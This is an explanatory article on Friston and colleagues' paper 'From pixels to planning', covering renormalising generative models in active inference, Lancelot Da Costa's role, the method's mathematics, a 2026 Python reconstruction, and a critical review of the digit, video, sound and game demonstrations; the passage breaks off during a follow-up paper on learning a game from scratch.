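# Renormalising generative models: "From pixels to planning" and Lancelot Da Costa's part in it

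## The paper, its authors and the problem it set out to solve

"From pixels to planning: scale-free active inference" is a paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and nine co-authors, including the mathematician Lancelot Da Costa. It works within active inference, a theory that treats perceiving, learning and acting as inference under one probabilistic model. The authors propose renormalising generative models (RGMs), which are hierarchies of discrete models in which each state at one level generates a short sequence of states for a group of variables at the level below. They apply the same construction to handwritten digits, short videos, birdsong, music and two simple games.

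In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) address a weakness in their own field, active inference, which researchers had largely confined to small problems. A flat (single-layer) model needs an entry for every state of the thing it describes. A ten-by-ten picture made of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. If the model treats the whole picture as one variable, its transition table needs the square of that number of entries, and each action needs its own table.

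### The parts of a discrete active-inference model

A small example can illustrate most of active inference's specialised vocabulary. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the sensation of warmth. The sensation is the observation, and the temperature of whatever gives off the heat is the hidden state, a cause that the agent must infer because it cannot observe it directly. Suppose an agent has a sensor that reads "warm" or "cool", and a stove in the next room is either lit or out.

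A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations, which specifies how the states cause the observations. A model of the stove might consist of even odds that it is lit, a 90% chance of a warm reading if it is lit, and a 20% chance of one if it is out. The model can be run forwards to generate readings, or inverted to calculate the probability that the stove is lit from a reading.

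A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model in which the next hidden state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, and the agent sees the states only through imperfect observations. One table, A, holds the probabilities of observations given states, and another, B, holds the transitions. Friston and colleagues generalise this standard model by adding paths, which are discrete variables that select which transition rule the hidden states follow. The agent controls some paths, such as tending a stove, but not others, such as damp wood burning badly.

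Exact inversion uses Bayes' rule, which divides by the total probability of the observation. That total is a sum over every possible hidden cause, and in large models nobody can compute it. The usual way round is to choose an approximate belief Q and adjust it until it minimises the variational free energy. With paths and unknown parameters left out, the formula is

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

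Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation, and E_Q is an average under the belief Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The first term is complexity, or how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, the average log probability of the sensor reading under the belief. Minimising F therefore means explaining the data well while keeping the belief as close to the prior as possible. After one warm reading, three candidate beliefs about the stove compare as follows.

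| Belief that the stove is lit | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the prior, unchanged) | 0 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| 82% (the answer from Bayes' rule) | 0.22 | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.80 |

F is lowest at the Bayesian answer, where it equals −ln P(o), the "surprise" of a warm reading, which is 0.60. Machine-learning researchers use F with the opposite sign and call it the evidence lower bound (ELBO). By Friston and colleagues' own equation, when the belief is exactly right, the divergence from the true posterior is zero and the free energy equals the surprise, though they write at one point that the free energy itself is zero.

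Variational free energy concerns observations that the agent already has. To choose among futures it needs a second score, the expected free energy of each path u:

G(u) = KL[Q(o | u) ‖ P(o | c)] + E_Q[H(o | s)] − E_Q[KL[Q(a | s, o, u) ‖ Q(a | s, u)]]

In this formula, s and o belong to the next time step, c stands for the agent's preferences, H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and a stands for the model's parameters. The first term is risk, the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Active inference writes preferences as probabilities, so an agent that likes warmth has a model in which warm readings are likely. The second term is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the state. The last term is the expected information gain about the parameters, often called novelty. A larger gain lowers G, and paths with a lower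 G receive a higher prior probability.

Suppose the agent's preferences give warm readings a probability of 90%, and it already knows its parameters, so the novelty term drops out. Tending the stove makes certain that it is lit, so risk is zero and ambiguity is 0.33. Leaving it alone keeps the 82% belief, with a risk of 0.07 and an ambiguity of 0.36. Tending has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.43, so the agent chooses it. The sum of risk and ambiguity also equals the expected penalty of the outcomes minus the expected information gain about the hidden state. If the agent leaves the stove alone, the next reading would tell it more about whether the stove is lit, a gain of 0.179. But the expected penalty is 0.605, so the total is still 0.43.

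These models learn mostly by counting. The agent keeps Dirichlet counts, which are running tallies of how often states and outcomes have occurred together, and computes its probabilities from them. If the tallies for a lit stove are nine warm readings and one cool, the model gives a 90% chance that a lit stove will be warm. Suppose the agent then gets another warm reading while it is 82% sure that the stove is lit. It adds 0.82 to the tally for "lit and warm" and 0.18 to the tally for "out and warm", which raises the 90% to about 91%. If the tallies had been 900 and 100, the same reading would have barely changed the probability. As Da Costa and colleagues point out, an agent that only adds to its counts grows steadily more confident, which suits a stable environment better than a changing one.

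### Why the flat model fails

This is easy with two states and two actions. In classical active inference, however, a policy is a whole sequence of actions, and the agent scores every sequence. Paul, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) calculated in *On efficient computation in active inference* that eight actions over fifteen time steps give about 35 trillion policies. A later scheme, sophisticated inference, also follows what the agent would observe and do after each step. With a hundred hidden states and no pruning, it would need about 3.5 × 10^43 calculations over the same fifteen steps.

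Researchers have proposed partial remedies. Paul and colleagues plan backwards from the last time step, and the computation this requires grows only in proportion to the horizon and to the numbers of states and actions. They demonstrated their method on grid-world tasks, where an agent moves between squares. Da Costa and colleagues had earlier discussed pruning, in which the agent stops evaluating a policy once its score falls far behind the best one. They judged that pruning alone could not handle long horizons and suggested hierarchical models as one explanation of how animals plan that far ahead. In such a model, slow transitions at a high level set the context for faster ones below, and each level needs to plan only a few of its own steps ahead.

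For pixels, the backward method doesn't solve the worse half of the problem, which is the number of states. The computation it needs is proportional to that number, so it is impractical when there are 10^30 states. A model of images or video needs fewer states to begin with, and Friston and colleagues turned to physics for a way to build one.

### The renormalisation group and the meaning of "scale-free"

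The renormalisation group is a set of methods for working out how the description of a physical system changes with the scale at which it is viewed. The standard illustration is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of atoms whose "spins" point up or down and interact only with their nearest neighbours. Its two parameters are the temperature and the strength of the coupling between neighbours.

In 1966 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed dividing the grid into blocks and replacing each block with a single "block spin", the average or the majority of the spins inside it. Blocks of two by two leave a quarter of the variables, at twice the original spacing (*Effective Field Theories*). According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), the block spins again behave like an Ising magnet, but with a new effective temperature and coupling. One can then group the block spins into blocks and repeat the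 process. Replacing many detailed variables with fewer summary variables that keep the structure of interest is called coarse-graining.

Each level matches the next only approximately. *Data Field Theory* (2026) notes that a blocking step introduces couplings that the microscopic model did not contain, so a physicist who keeps the simple form is dropping terms. At certain parameter values, called fixed points, further blocking changes nothing. The system then looks the same at every magnification, so physicists call it scale-invariant.

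In an RGM, groups of pixels take the place of the blocks, and one state at the next level up summarises each group. Friston and colleagues also coarse-grain time, so that a short sequence of states at one level becomes a single state above it. They describe the paper's contribution as discrete models that are renormalisable "in state-space and time". The mathematical form of the model and of the rules for updating beliefs stays the same from level to level, but the parameters change. "Scale-free" in the title therefore means that the same form recurs at every level. This is a weaker claim than a physicist makes for a magnet at a fixed point, where the parameters also stay the same.

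The authors argue that good models ought to have this structure. Citing earlier work by Friston, they say that any random dynamical system whose parts interact sparsely is renormalisable, so a generative model that reproduces the process behind the data must be renormalisable too. That conclusion seems too strong, since a model can predict data well without copying the process that produced them. The argument also doesn't establish which variables to group. Friston and colleagues write that the right choice of coarse-graining can "effectively dissolve the scaling problem", so much depends on that choice. Square blocks are a natural choice for pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to depend on each other. The authors concede in their conclusion that the restriction to such blocks could count as a limitation, and that other kinds of data would need a grouping with its own justification.

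### Publication history

The authors posted the preprint on arXiv in July 2024. *Frontiers in Network Physiology* received the manuscript on 3 November 2024, accepted it on 2 April 2025 and published it on 18 June 2025. The journal classes *From pixels to planning* (2025) as a "Hypothesis and Theory" article.

The article also carries a dedication, signed by Friston alone, to Hermann Haken, the physicist who founded synergetics, the study of how many interacting parts produce order on a larger scale. Haken died in August 2024, after the preprint appeared. The article seems to belong to the journal's memorial collection for him, *Self-Organization of Complex Physiological Networks*. Eckehard Schöll, who edited the article, and Viktor Jirsa, one of its two reviewers, are among the collection's five editors. The journal version adds passages that connect the work with Haken's. In the dedication,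 Friston writes that if the world behaves as Haken described, a model suited to it will have the same scale invariance.

Nine of the ten authors, all except Thomas Parr, list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that sells active-inference software. The preprint nevertheless states that the authors have "no disclosures or conflict of interest". The journal version corrects this and lists the nine as employees of the VERSES Research Lab. Their interest is direct because the paper claims an efficiency advantage for the kind of method the company sells.

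### Da Costa's part

Da Costa is the fourth of the ten authors. The journal's contribution statement credits all ten with conceptualisation, formal analysis, and reviewing and editing the text, and credits only Friston with writing the original draft. It does not attribute any particular idea, derivation or demonstration to Da Costa, so there is no basis for calling RGMs, or any component of them, his invention.

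His earlier work has a clearer place in the paper. Friston and colleagues cite the 2020 synthesis, along with older work by other researchers, for planning as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of inferring them. They also cite it for the several ways of breaking expected free energy into parts. Da Costa was first author of the synthesis, published in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in December 2020. It derived in one place a theory that earlier papers had developed piecemeal, and credited the process theory at its centre to one of them. RGMs are partly an attempt to solve structure learning, the problem of how an agent acquires the form of its model rather than the numbers in it. In the synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues had described this as an area where nobody had yet laid out a complete set of mechanisms.

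Da Costa listed Imperial College London and University College London (UCL) as his affiliations on the 2020 paper, and UCL and VERSES on both versions of "From pixels to planning". By 2026 he was at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, the affiliation he gives in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026). That paper reconstructs the method, and lists Friston next to last and Da Costa last among its authors.

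## How a renormalising generative model is built and used

Each level of an RGM has its own A table of observations and B table of transitions, with a separate slice of B for each path. Two more tables, D and E, connect the levels. For each higher-level state, D gives the probabilities of a lower group's initial state, and E gives the probabilities of its path. The higher state therefore sets where the lower group starts and which transition rule it follows, and the group's own B table produces the rest of the short sequence.

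Zaghw and colleagues explain that D and E are the higher level's likelihood tables, and that its "observations" are the states and paths the model infers one level down. The model uses these tables to pass evidence upwards during recognition and predictions downwards during generation.

### The one-parent rule

Every lower group in an RGM has exactly one parent, which keeps the tables small. Suppose a parent with K possible values has four children with M values each. The children are independent of one another once the parent's value is known, so four tables of M × K entries are enough. With M = 10 and K = 50, that makes 2,000 entries. A single table over every combination of the four children would have M⁴ × K entries, or 500,000. Extra parents would also make the tables larger. A child with two parents of 50 values each would need a table of 25,000 entries, and a third such parent would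 multiply that by 50.

The saving depends on K staying small. Four children with ten values each can form 10,000 combinations, so a parent would need 10,000 states to represent them all. An RGM avoids this by having states only for the combinations that occur in its training data. Its size therefore depends on how varied those data are rather than on how many pictures are possible.

The rule also restricts what the model can represent. Two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a block boundary may share no ancestor until several levels up. The journal version of *From pixels to planning* says that the scheme is not fully general, because the states at each level must predict separate local regions of the level below. Its example is one object partly hiding another. An RGM stores the patterns along the edge where the two objects meet, then patterns of those patterns. It can therefore generate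 the scene without representing how many objects are in it, but it cannot infer how the scene would look if the hidden object were in front.

### Fast structure learning

The procedure that builds the hierarchy is fast structure learning. For video, it has seven steps:

1. Tile the input. The procedure divides each frame into small squares, and each tile also covers two successive frames and three colour channels.
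2. Apply singular value decomposition to each tile. This finds the patterns that account for most of the variation across the training data, and describes the tile as a list of weights on those patterns.
3. Quantise the weights, rounding each one to a few discrete levels. The video models use between five and 17.
4. Group neighbouring tiles, usually two by two, and give each distinct combination in the training data its own state.
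5. Record each distinct transition between states. If a state has more than one successor, put the additional transitions on additional paths.
6. Cut the sequence into pairs of time steps, and summarise each pair by its initial state and its path.
7. Treat these summaries as the data for the next level, and repeat from the grouping step until one group covers the whole input.

A model of still images needs no transitions or paths. The model of handwritten digits divides a 32 × 32-pixel image into 64 tiles of 4 × 4 pixels. It combines these into 16 groups, then four, then one. A final level connects the whole-image states to the ten digit labels.

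The decomposition and the rounding lose information, because the procedure drops the weaker patterns and approximates the rest. The procedure then records the results exactly, so the finished model can reproduce every quantised training example. Recording only the forms that occur is essential even for one tile, because 16 weights with seven possible levels each allow about 33 trillion forms.

When the model represents a sequence, each level has half as many time steps as the level below, so one state at the top of a three-level model covers four time steps at the bottom. "From pixels to planning" calls these top-level states events.

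Square blocks suit images, but the software also has a more general way to choose groups, which Zaghw and colleagues describe. The software calculates the mutual information between every pair of variables, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The principal eigenvector of the matrix of these values gives high scores to variables that share a lot of information. The routine puts the highest-scoring variables in a group, removes them and repeats. This is an approximation, because checking every possible grouping would take too long. The data determine which variables belong together, but someone still has to set the maximum group size and the number of time steps to merge.

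### A worked example

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the recording step with two binary variables that together take the values (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn. This sequence has three distinct patterns, so the procedure creates three states and rewrites it as 1, 2, 2, 3. In the A tables, state 1 predicts (0,0), state 2 predicts (0,1) and state 3 predicts (1,1), each with certainty.

The transitions are 1→2, 2→2 and 2→3. State 2 has two successors, so it needs a second path. Path 1 contains 1→2 and 2→2, and path 2 contains 2→3. The data do not show what follows state 3.

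Cutting the sequence into pairs gives (1, 2), then (2, 3). The first pair starts in state 1 and follows path 1, and the second starts in state 2 and follows path 2. These combinations of state and path differ, so the level above has two events, with the following entries in D and E.

| Table | Entry | Event 1 | Event 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | starts in state 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | starts in state 2 | 0 | 1 |
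| D | starts in state 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | follows path 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | follows path 2 | 0 | 1 |

The model regenerates the sequence starting from event 1. D puts the lower group in state 1, E selects path 1, and B moves the group to state 2, producing (0,0) and then (0,1). Event 2 follows and produces (0,1) and (1,1) in the same way. Neither event contains the transition 2→2 between the two pairs, but the step from event 1 to event 2 reproduces it.

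The result depends on where the sequence is cut into pairs. If the model received the same sequence starting from the second item, the first pair would be 2, 2, which matches no event at the top level. The authors add small counts to the tables after construction, so a mismatch has a low probability instead of zero. The model can then choose the nearest existing event, but it does not create a new one.

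### Active learning

After construction, the model can refine its tables with more data. Ordinary learning would add every new observation to the Dirichlet counts. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues instead treat each addition as a choice between updating and not updating, and call this active learning. The rule is

P(update) = 1 / (1 + exp{α[G(a + Δa) − G(a)]})

G(a) = −I(o; s) − E[ln P(o | c)]

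new counts = a + P(update) × Δa

Here a is the current counts and Δa is the proposed addition. I(o; s) is the mutual information between observations and hidden states, calculated by dividing the whole table of counts by its total and treating the result as a joint distribution. The second term of G is the expected cost of outcomes the agent does not prefer. The precision α sets how strict the gate is, and at high values the model makes either the whole update or none of it.

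In the stove model, suppose the tallies are nine warm readings and one cool for a lit stove, and two warm and eight cool for an unlit one. Without preferences, only the mutual information matters, and it is 0.275. If a warm reading arrives while the model is certain that the stove is lit, adding it to the tallies would raise the mutual information to 0.285. With α at 512, the value "From pixels to planning" uses for digits, the probability of updating is then 99%. If the model is certain that the stove is unlit, adding the warm reading would lower the mutual information to 0.221, and the probability of updating is practically zero.

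This makes the tables sharper but can also make them less accurate. In this example, an unlit stove gives a warm reading one time in five. The gate would at first accept the cool readings and reject the warm ones, so the model's estimate would fall below the true 20%. The gate becomes less strict as the tallies grow, because each new reading changes the table less. Zaghw and colleagues note that the gate can reject an addition that is valid under the ordinary counting rule.

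They also note that the code applies the gate to transitions as well as likelihoods, and that it has an optional memory setting that scales the tallies down after each update. The total then levels off at a chosen value, so the model does not keep growing more confident.

### Message timing across levels

During recognition, a higher level passes predictions down through D and E. The level below combines them with its own evidence and updates its beliefs twice, once for each time step in the pair. It then passes its inferred initial state and path back up. Each of its updates requires two at the next level down, so in a three-level model the top level updates once for every two updates in the middle and four at the bottom.

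Suppose the model in the worked example starts with even odds on its two events and observes (0,1). The lower level infers state 2, but both paths remain equally probable, so it gives even odds to (0,1) and (1,1) as the next observation. If (1,1) follows, the lower level infers path 2 and passes state 2 and path 2 to the top level, which infers event 2. The top level's belief changes only once the pair is complete, which is too late to help predict the second item. In return, the messages in the demonstrations run only forwards in time, so the model can process a stream as it arrives without storing it.

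### Inductive inference

RGMs plan with a method that Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, called inductive planning. *From pixels to planning* calls it inductive inference. The method starts at a goal state and finds every state from which one allowed transition reaches it. It then finds the states that lead to those, and continues until it reaches the agent's present state. The number of backward steps is the length of the shortest route. States from which the agent could no longer reach the goal in the remaining steps receive a high cost, H, and the probability of each path becomes

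P(u) = σ(−G(u) − H(u))

where σ is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose event 1 can lead to event 2 or event 3. Event 2 leads to the goal, event 4, while event 3 leads back to event 1. The method works backwards from event 4 to event 2 and then event 1, so the goal is two steps from event 1. The agent cannot get from event 3 to the goal in the one remaining step, so event 3 receives the high cost and the agent chooses event 2. If several routes were equally short, the agent would choose between them using the expected free energy G.

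The method needs little computation because it treats each transition as either possible or impossible. Any transition whose probability exceeds a small threshold counts as possible, so the method can choose a short but unreliable route over a longer, safer one. It also requires precise beliefs about the hidden states. An RGM suits this requirement because its construction gives each recorded pattern its own state.

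In the games, the RGM plans only at the top level, where the goals are events that contain a reward. Each event lasts four time steps, so a plan that reaches 64 time steps ahead needs only 16 steps from event to event. The chosen event generates predictions at each level below, down to the picture on the screen, and the agent makes the movement whose result best matches the prediction. The model does not explicitly represent the movement.

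### Differences from convolutional networks and transformers

*From pixels to planning* describes RGMs as discrete counterparts of deep convolutional neural networks, which also build up large patterns from small ones. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in an image (weight sharing). The RGMs in the paper have separate tables for each position because, the paper explains, different parts of an image vary in different ways. For example, the edges of a digit image hardly change from one example to the next, so they need fewer patterns than the centre. However, a stroke learned in one corner has to be learned again in another. Using the same tables everywhere would give the discrete equivalent of a convolutional network.

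RGMs also differ from the transformers behind large language models, which are autoregressive: they predict the next item directly from the items before it. An RGM uses past observations to infer the present states and paths, then generates what comes next from those. At each level, the next state depends only on the present state and path. An RGM can still model longer patterns because a state at a higher level persists while several steps pass below.

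### The 2026 reconstruction

The original paper presents the mathematics compactly, and many details of the method are only in its MATLAB code, which is part of SPM (Statistical Parametric Mapping), a software package best known for analysing brain scans. In August 2026, Karim Zaghw, Andrew Pashea, Marc Pritsch, Wouter Nuijten, Friston and Da Costa published a fuller derivation and a Python translation of the relevant routines.

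Zaghw and colleagues tested the Python translation by running it and the MATLAB version on the same inputs and comparing both intermediate and final results. Most numbers had to agree to within one part in ten million, and array sizes and other discrete quantities had to match exactly. For steps that involve chance, the Python version reused the MATLAB version's random choices. Zaghw and colleagues report that all the tests passed.

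The paper counts three demonstrations from the SPM library but names and describes only two, Drone VI and Atari III. In Drone VI, a simulated drone plans where to look in a three-dimensional scene with a moving object, and the software builds a hierarchy from the resulting sequences of states. Atari III learns a simplified version of Pong from random play, keeps adding structure that leads to its goals, and then compresses the model. Neither covers the digits, bird videos or music of the original paper.

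The grouping step is the one exception to the close match. When the Python version chose the groups in Atari III by itself, 51 of the 58 matched the MATLAB groups. The authors say the agent's behaviour stayed the same. For the drone, they also allow for differences in group order.

The tests are good evidence that the Python code does what the MATLAB code does. They do not show that the method works well, and the authors explicitly say they are not independent validation. The authors did not measure speed or compare RGMs with other methods. Two of the six also worked on the original paper, so the reconstruction is not an outside replication. Its main value is that other researchers can now inspect and test the method without MATLAB.

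The reconstruction also identifies four places where the code differs from the published equations.

- The equations average the logarithms of uncertain probabilities, while the code takes the logarithm of the average. With tallies of nine warm readings and one cool for a lit stove, the code gives a cool reading a probability of 10%, but the equations weight it as if the probability were about 6%. With tallies of 900 and 100, the two almost agree.
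- The equations use smoothing, in which later observations can revise beliefs about earlier moments. The code uses filtering, which predicts the present state and corrects the prediction with the current observation. An optional replay can revise earlier beliefs afterwards.
- The equations compare models with and without a new state, and keep the state only if it improves the score. Fast structure learning skips the comparison and constructs states directly from the patterns in the data, so a chance pattern can gain a state as easily as a meaningful one.
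- The equations pass probabilities between levels, while fast structure learning passes up a single state and path. If two patterns are almost equally likely, the next level is built as if the choice between them were certain.

The last two matter most for the claim that RGMs learn their own structure from a few examples. The published theory justifies adding a state by the improvement it brings, but the procedure that builds the models adds states without checking for any improvement.

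### What "renormalising" means here

Zaghw and colleagues describe fast structure learning as renormalisation in an "operational sense", meaning that it coarse-grains the variables and keeps the form of the model. They leave a formal treatment of the renormalisation-group interpretation to future work. In physics, a renormalisation step also maps the parameters at one scale to those at the next. Fast structure learning instead maps data to coarser data, then gets new parameters by counting from the result. Nobody has derived a rule that takes the tables at one level to the tables at the next, or shown which properties of the original system the coarse-graining preserves.

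*From pixels to planning* acknowledges part of this gap in a footnote, which says that a more thorough treatment would work out which variables are conditionally independent within and between groups. For now, "renormalising" accurately describes repeated coarse-graining, but it does not imply the mathematical guarantees that a physicist might expect from the word.

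## What the demonstrations on images, video, sound and games found

Very little data is enough to build an RGM, but that matters only if the model works on data it has not seen. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues call it "self-evident" that their methods are generally more sample efficient than existing machine learning, meaning that they need less data to reach a given performance. They also decline there to benchmark any of their examples, on the grounds that active inference aims to maximise model evidence instead of accuracy. Only the digit experiment reports an accuracy score on new data, so it offers the most direct check of the claim.

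### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The authors enlarged the images slightly, smoothed them and evened out their contrast. They assumed that people write each digit in about a dozen ways, and gave fast structure learning the first 13 examples of each. This took a few seconds on a personal computer and produced a model that stored all 130 images.

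The authors added counts of 1/16 to the tables, then showed the model the first 10,000 training images once each, with the correct label fixed at the top level. The active-learning gate admitted about 20% of them. The mutual information in the tables had almost stopped rising after about 5,000 images, and the authors suggest using this plateau as a signal to stop training.

The finished model classified 95.1% of the test images correctly. It also gave each image an ELBO, which estimates how probable the image is under the model, whichever digit it shows. When the authors kept only the half of the images with the highest ELBOs, accuracy rose to 99.8%, which implies that accuracy on the other half was about 90.4%.

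The main text of the preprint describes a test set of 1,000 unseen images, which would mean about 49 errors, with one in the upper half and 48 in the lower. One error among 500 images is too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and a true rate of up to about 1% would be consistent with it. *From pixels to planning* is also unclear about which images were used, because a caption describes the same results as covering 10,000 training images.

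The authors write that the model reached "state-of-the-art classification accuracy on a self-selected subset of test data". Two older papers give error rates for other methods with similar amounts of training data. *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) compares a convolutional network with a scattering classifier, which passes images through fixed filters and learns only a simple classifier on their output. *An Algorithm for Learning Shape and Appearance Models without Annotations* (2018) describes a method closer to an RGM, which learns a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the one that best explains a new image.

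| Method | 1,000 training images | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 3.21% | 2.53% | 1.52% | 0.85% |
| Scattering classifier (PCA version) | 2.38% | 1.76% | 1.27% | 1.2% |
| Shape and appearance model | | | about 0.85% | about 0.85% |
| RGM | | | | 4.9% |

The shape and appearance model is the closest comparison because, like the RGM, it is a generative model that learned from the first 10,000 training images. Its error rate on the full test set was less than a fifth of the RGM's.

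Even in the 2,000 column, where it arguably belongs because it learned from only about a fifth of the images, the RGM would have the highest error rate. Both methods in the 2011 comparison did better with 1,000 images. The gate also had to process all 10,000 labelled images to decide which to admit, so someone still had to collect and label them. The RGM processes each image only once, while neural networks usually go through their training data many times. Using a single pass may save computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples needed.

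The 99.8% figure should be compared with the accuracy of other classifiers when they, too, can set aside the half of the images they find hardest. A classifier with a 0.85% error rate makes 85 mistakes on 10,000 images. If it set aside half the images at random, its accuracy on the rest would still be about 99.15%. To reach 99.8%, it would have to use its confidence scores to set aside at least 75 of the 85 images it gets wrong. Many classifiers might manage this, but Friston and colleagues did not test any, so they have not shown that their result is state of the art.

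Nearly all of the mistakes fell in the lower half, so a low ELBO is a good warning of a likely error. A system could use it to pass difficult cases to a person.

### Video and sound

The video and sound demonstrations each use a single source of training data. For sound, the authors first convert the recording into an image of how much energy it has at each frequency over time. The procedure that groups neighbouring pixels in a video then groups neighbouring frequencies and moments in this image.

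| Demonstration | Data used to build the structure | Events | Length of each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove flapping its wings | Two cycles of 32 frames | 8 | 4 frames |
| Ball following a chaotic path | 512 frames | 64 | 8 frames |
| Robin feeding and preening | 128 frames | 16 | 8 frames |
| Crossbill calls | About 8 seconds | 8 | About 1 second |
| Jazz piano | 36 seconds | 16 | 2.24 seconds |

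In each case, the number of events multiplied by their length equals the length of the training data, or of one wing cycle for the dove. The top level therefore has a separate event for every stretch of the clip, except that the dove's second wing cycle reuses the events of the first. The authors say that the robin repeats stereotyped behaviours, but no two stretches of that clip were similar enough to share an event. The models still compress the clips by dropping detail within each tile and storing each recurring local pattern only once.

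The dove and robin models replay their clips. The last dove event leads back to the first, so the model could generate four wing cycles after learning from two. In a second test, the model received only one quadrant of the picture and had filled in the other three by the sixth frame. This delay fits the timing of messages between levels, because the top level receives its first complete event after four frames. The task was fairly easy, since the model had learned only eight events and had to identify which one was under way.

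The robin test removed whole frames instead of parts of them. The model saw four frames, then received no usable input for the next four, but its predictions still followed the bird's movement. The authors compare the opening frames to a prompt for generative AI, but the model had learned only one continuation of them, the one in the clip.

The crossbill model does more than replay its recording because it chooses at random what to play when the recording ends. The recording stops after the eighth event, so the model has no information about what comes next and gives every event equal odds. In the 32-second sample that the authors generated, the model played all eight events, repeated the last and then jumped to the sixth. A caption in the preprint describes the result as "indistinguishable from a bird", but the authors report no listening test.

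For the jazz piano, the model learned its jumps from data. After building the structure, the authors played it more segments of music, and it learned that the last bar could lead back to either of two earlier bars. It then generated 32 bars by alternating between eight-bar sequences. When the authors played the original recording, the model's predictions synchronised with it almost immediately. They compare this to a musician playing with an accompanist, though the model had already learned from the piece being played. The recording is two minutes long according to the main text but 36 seconds according to the preprint's caption, which matches 16 bars of 2.24 seconds each.

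The most demanding of these tests uses the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of convection. Their solutions are chaotic, meaning that they never settle into a repeating cycle and that tiny initial differences grow quickly. The authors added random disturbances and made a video of a white ball whose position followed two of the three variables. They built the structure from the first 512 frames and used the next 512 to learn how likely each event was to follow another.

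They then showed the model 128 frames from the training data, obscured the next 128, and let it run on its own output for another 256. The ball kept moving in a way that looked chaotic. This is better evidence of learning than the bird videos, because the model had to learn probabilities for switching between events and could produce new sequences of them. But the evidence consists of pictures of the path, and the authors do not measure whether the generated motion has the same statistics as the Lorenz system.

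The crossbill, jazz and Lorenz models can all put familiar events in a new order. None of the demonstrations shows an RGM producing substantially new content, such as a bar of piano music that was not in the recording or a robin making a movement absent from the clip. Testing for this would need many training clips and others held back for comparison.

### Pong and Breakout

The games are simplified versions of Pong and Breakout that the authors wrote, not the original games running in an Atari emulator. In their Pong, the screen is a 12 × 9 grid, and each cell contains the background, the ball or one of three parts of the paddle. The ball moves one cell at each time step, and the paddle moves one cell left or right or stays still. Each cell is drawn as a block of 32 × 32 pixels, which makes the picture larger without adding any information.

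The authors generated 21,280 frames in which the paddle moved at random. They kept 1,024 of them, taken from stretches of play that started and ended with the paddle hitting the ball and contained no misses. Fast structure learning took about 18 seconds to turn these frames into a three-level model. The model represented the 256 four-step segments in these frames with 233 events, so a few segments recurred.

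The reward is used only to select the frames, but this is enough to turn a model that predicts the game into one that plays it. For example, when the ball falls towards the left of the screen under random play, the paddle sometimes reaches it and sometimes misses. The selected frames include only the occasions when it reaches the ball, so the model predicts that the paddle will end up on the left. The agent then fulfils this prediction by moving the paddle there.

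Several routes can lead to the same hit, and inductive inference picks the shortest. The preprint reports that the agent could reach a hit within 16 events from most states, while the journal version gives six or fewer from all but the final states.

In the one test run that "From pixels to planning" reports, the agent played for 512 frames with slightly random choices of movement and never missed the ball. Its ELBO rose for about the first 400 frames, which means it became more confident in its predictions, although it was already playing without mistakes. The paper does not compare the agent with any other.

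The figure of 1,024 frames makes the learning look more efficient than it was. The authors selected these from 21,280 frames of play, and they had to know which frames contained hits and misses. Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, normally counts all of the agent's interaction with the game, which would be 21,280 frames before the RGM started to play. The approach also depends on random play succeeding fairly often, which is likely on such a small grid. A game where random actions almost never earn a reward would provide few useful stretches to select.

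Breakout was harder. The agent had to hit a ball at rows of targets, and hitting any target removed its whole row. After a miss or a completed game, the ball reappeared in a random position near the centre. The authors used 2,048 selected frames, but do not say how many frames of random play they came from. This time the agent sometimes missed, though the paper gives no miss rate. After a miss, the agent waited until the game reached a situation it recognised, then resumed successful play.

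This behaviour illustrates a weakness of the models. "From pixels to planning" calls them "necessarily brittle" because they cannot recognise or respond to events they have not encountered. Selecting only successful stretches makes this worse, because the agent gets no examples of recovering from a mistake.

### Learning a game from scratch

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, *Entropy*, September 2025) is a follow-up paper that addresses some of these problems. It describes a way for an agent to build a model of a game without curated examples of good play. Da Costa is the corresponding author. The contribution statement credits all ten authors with the concept, but only Friston with the method, the software and the first draft. Nine of the ten list an affiliation with VERSES, yet the paper declares no conflict of interest.

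The new game combines elements of Pong and Breakout on the same 12 × 9 grid. A moving paddle passes its momentum to the ball, and only the central targets give a reward. The agent incurs a loss if it misses the ball or if one of three falling bombs lands on the paddle, unless the ball protects the paddle. Besides the grid's 108 cells, the model receives separate signals for reward, punishment and the position of the paddle.

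In the first of three learning phases, the procedure groups the signals by their mutual information, using 10,000 frames of random play. These groups replace the square blocks of the earlier paper and result in a model with two levels.

In the second phase, the model learns from random games of 100 frames that contain at least one reward. Unlike in the earlier paper, these games can contain mistakes. After each game, the procedure removes transitions that lead to a loss, along with any state that is more than 32 transitions from a rewarded state in both directions. The remaining pieces of different games gradually join up. If one game contains a path from a position to a reward, and another contains a path to that position from an earlier reward, the model can combine them into a route that neither game contained.

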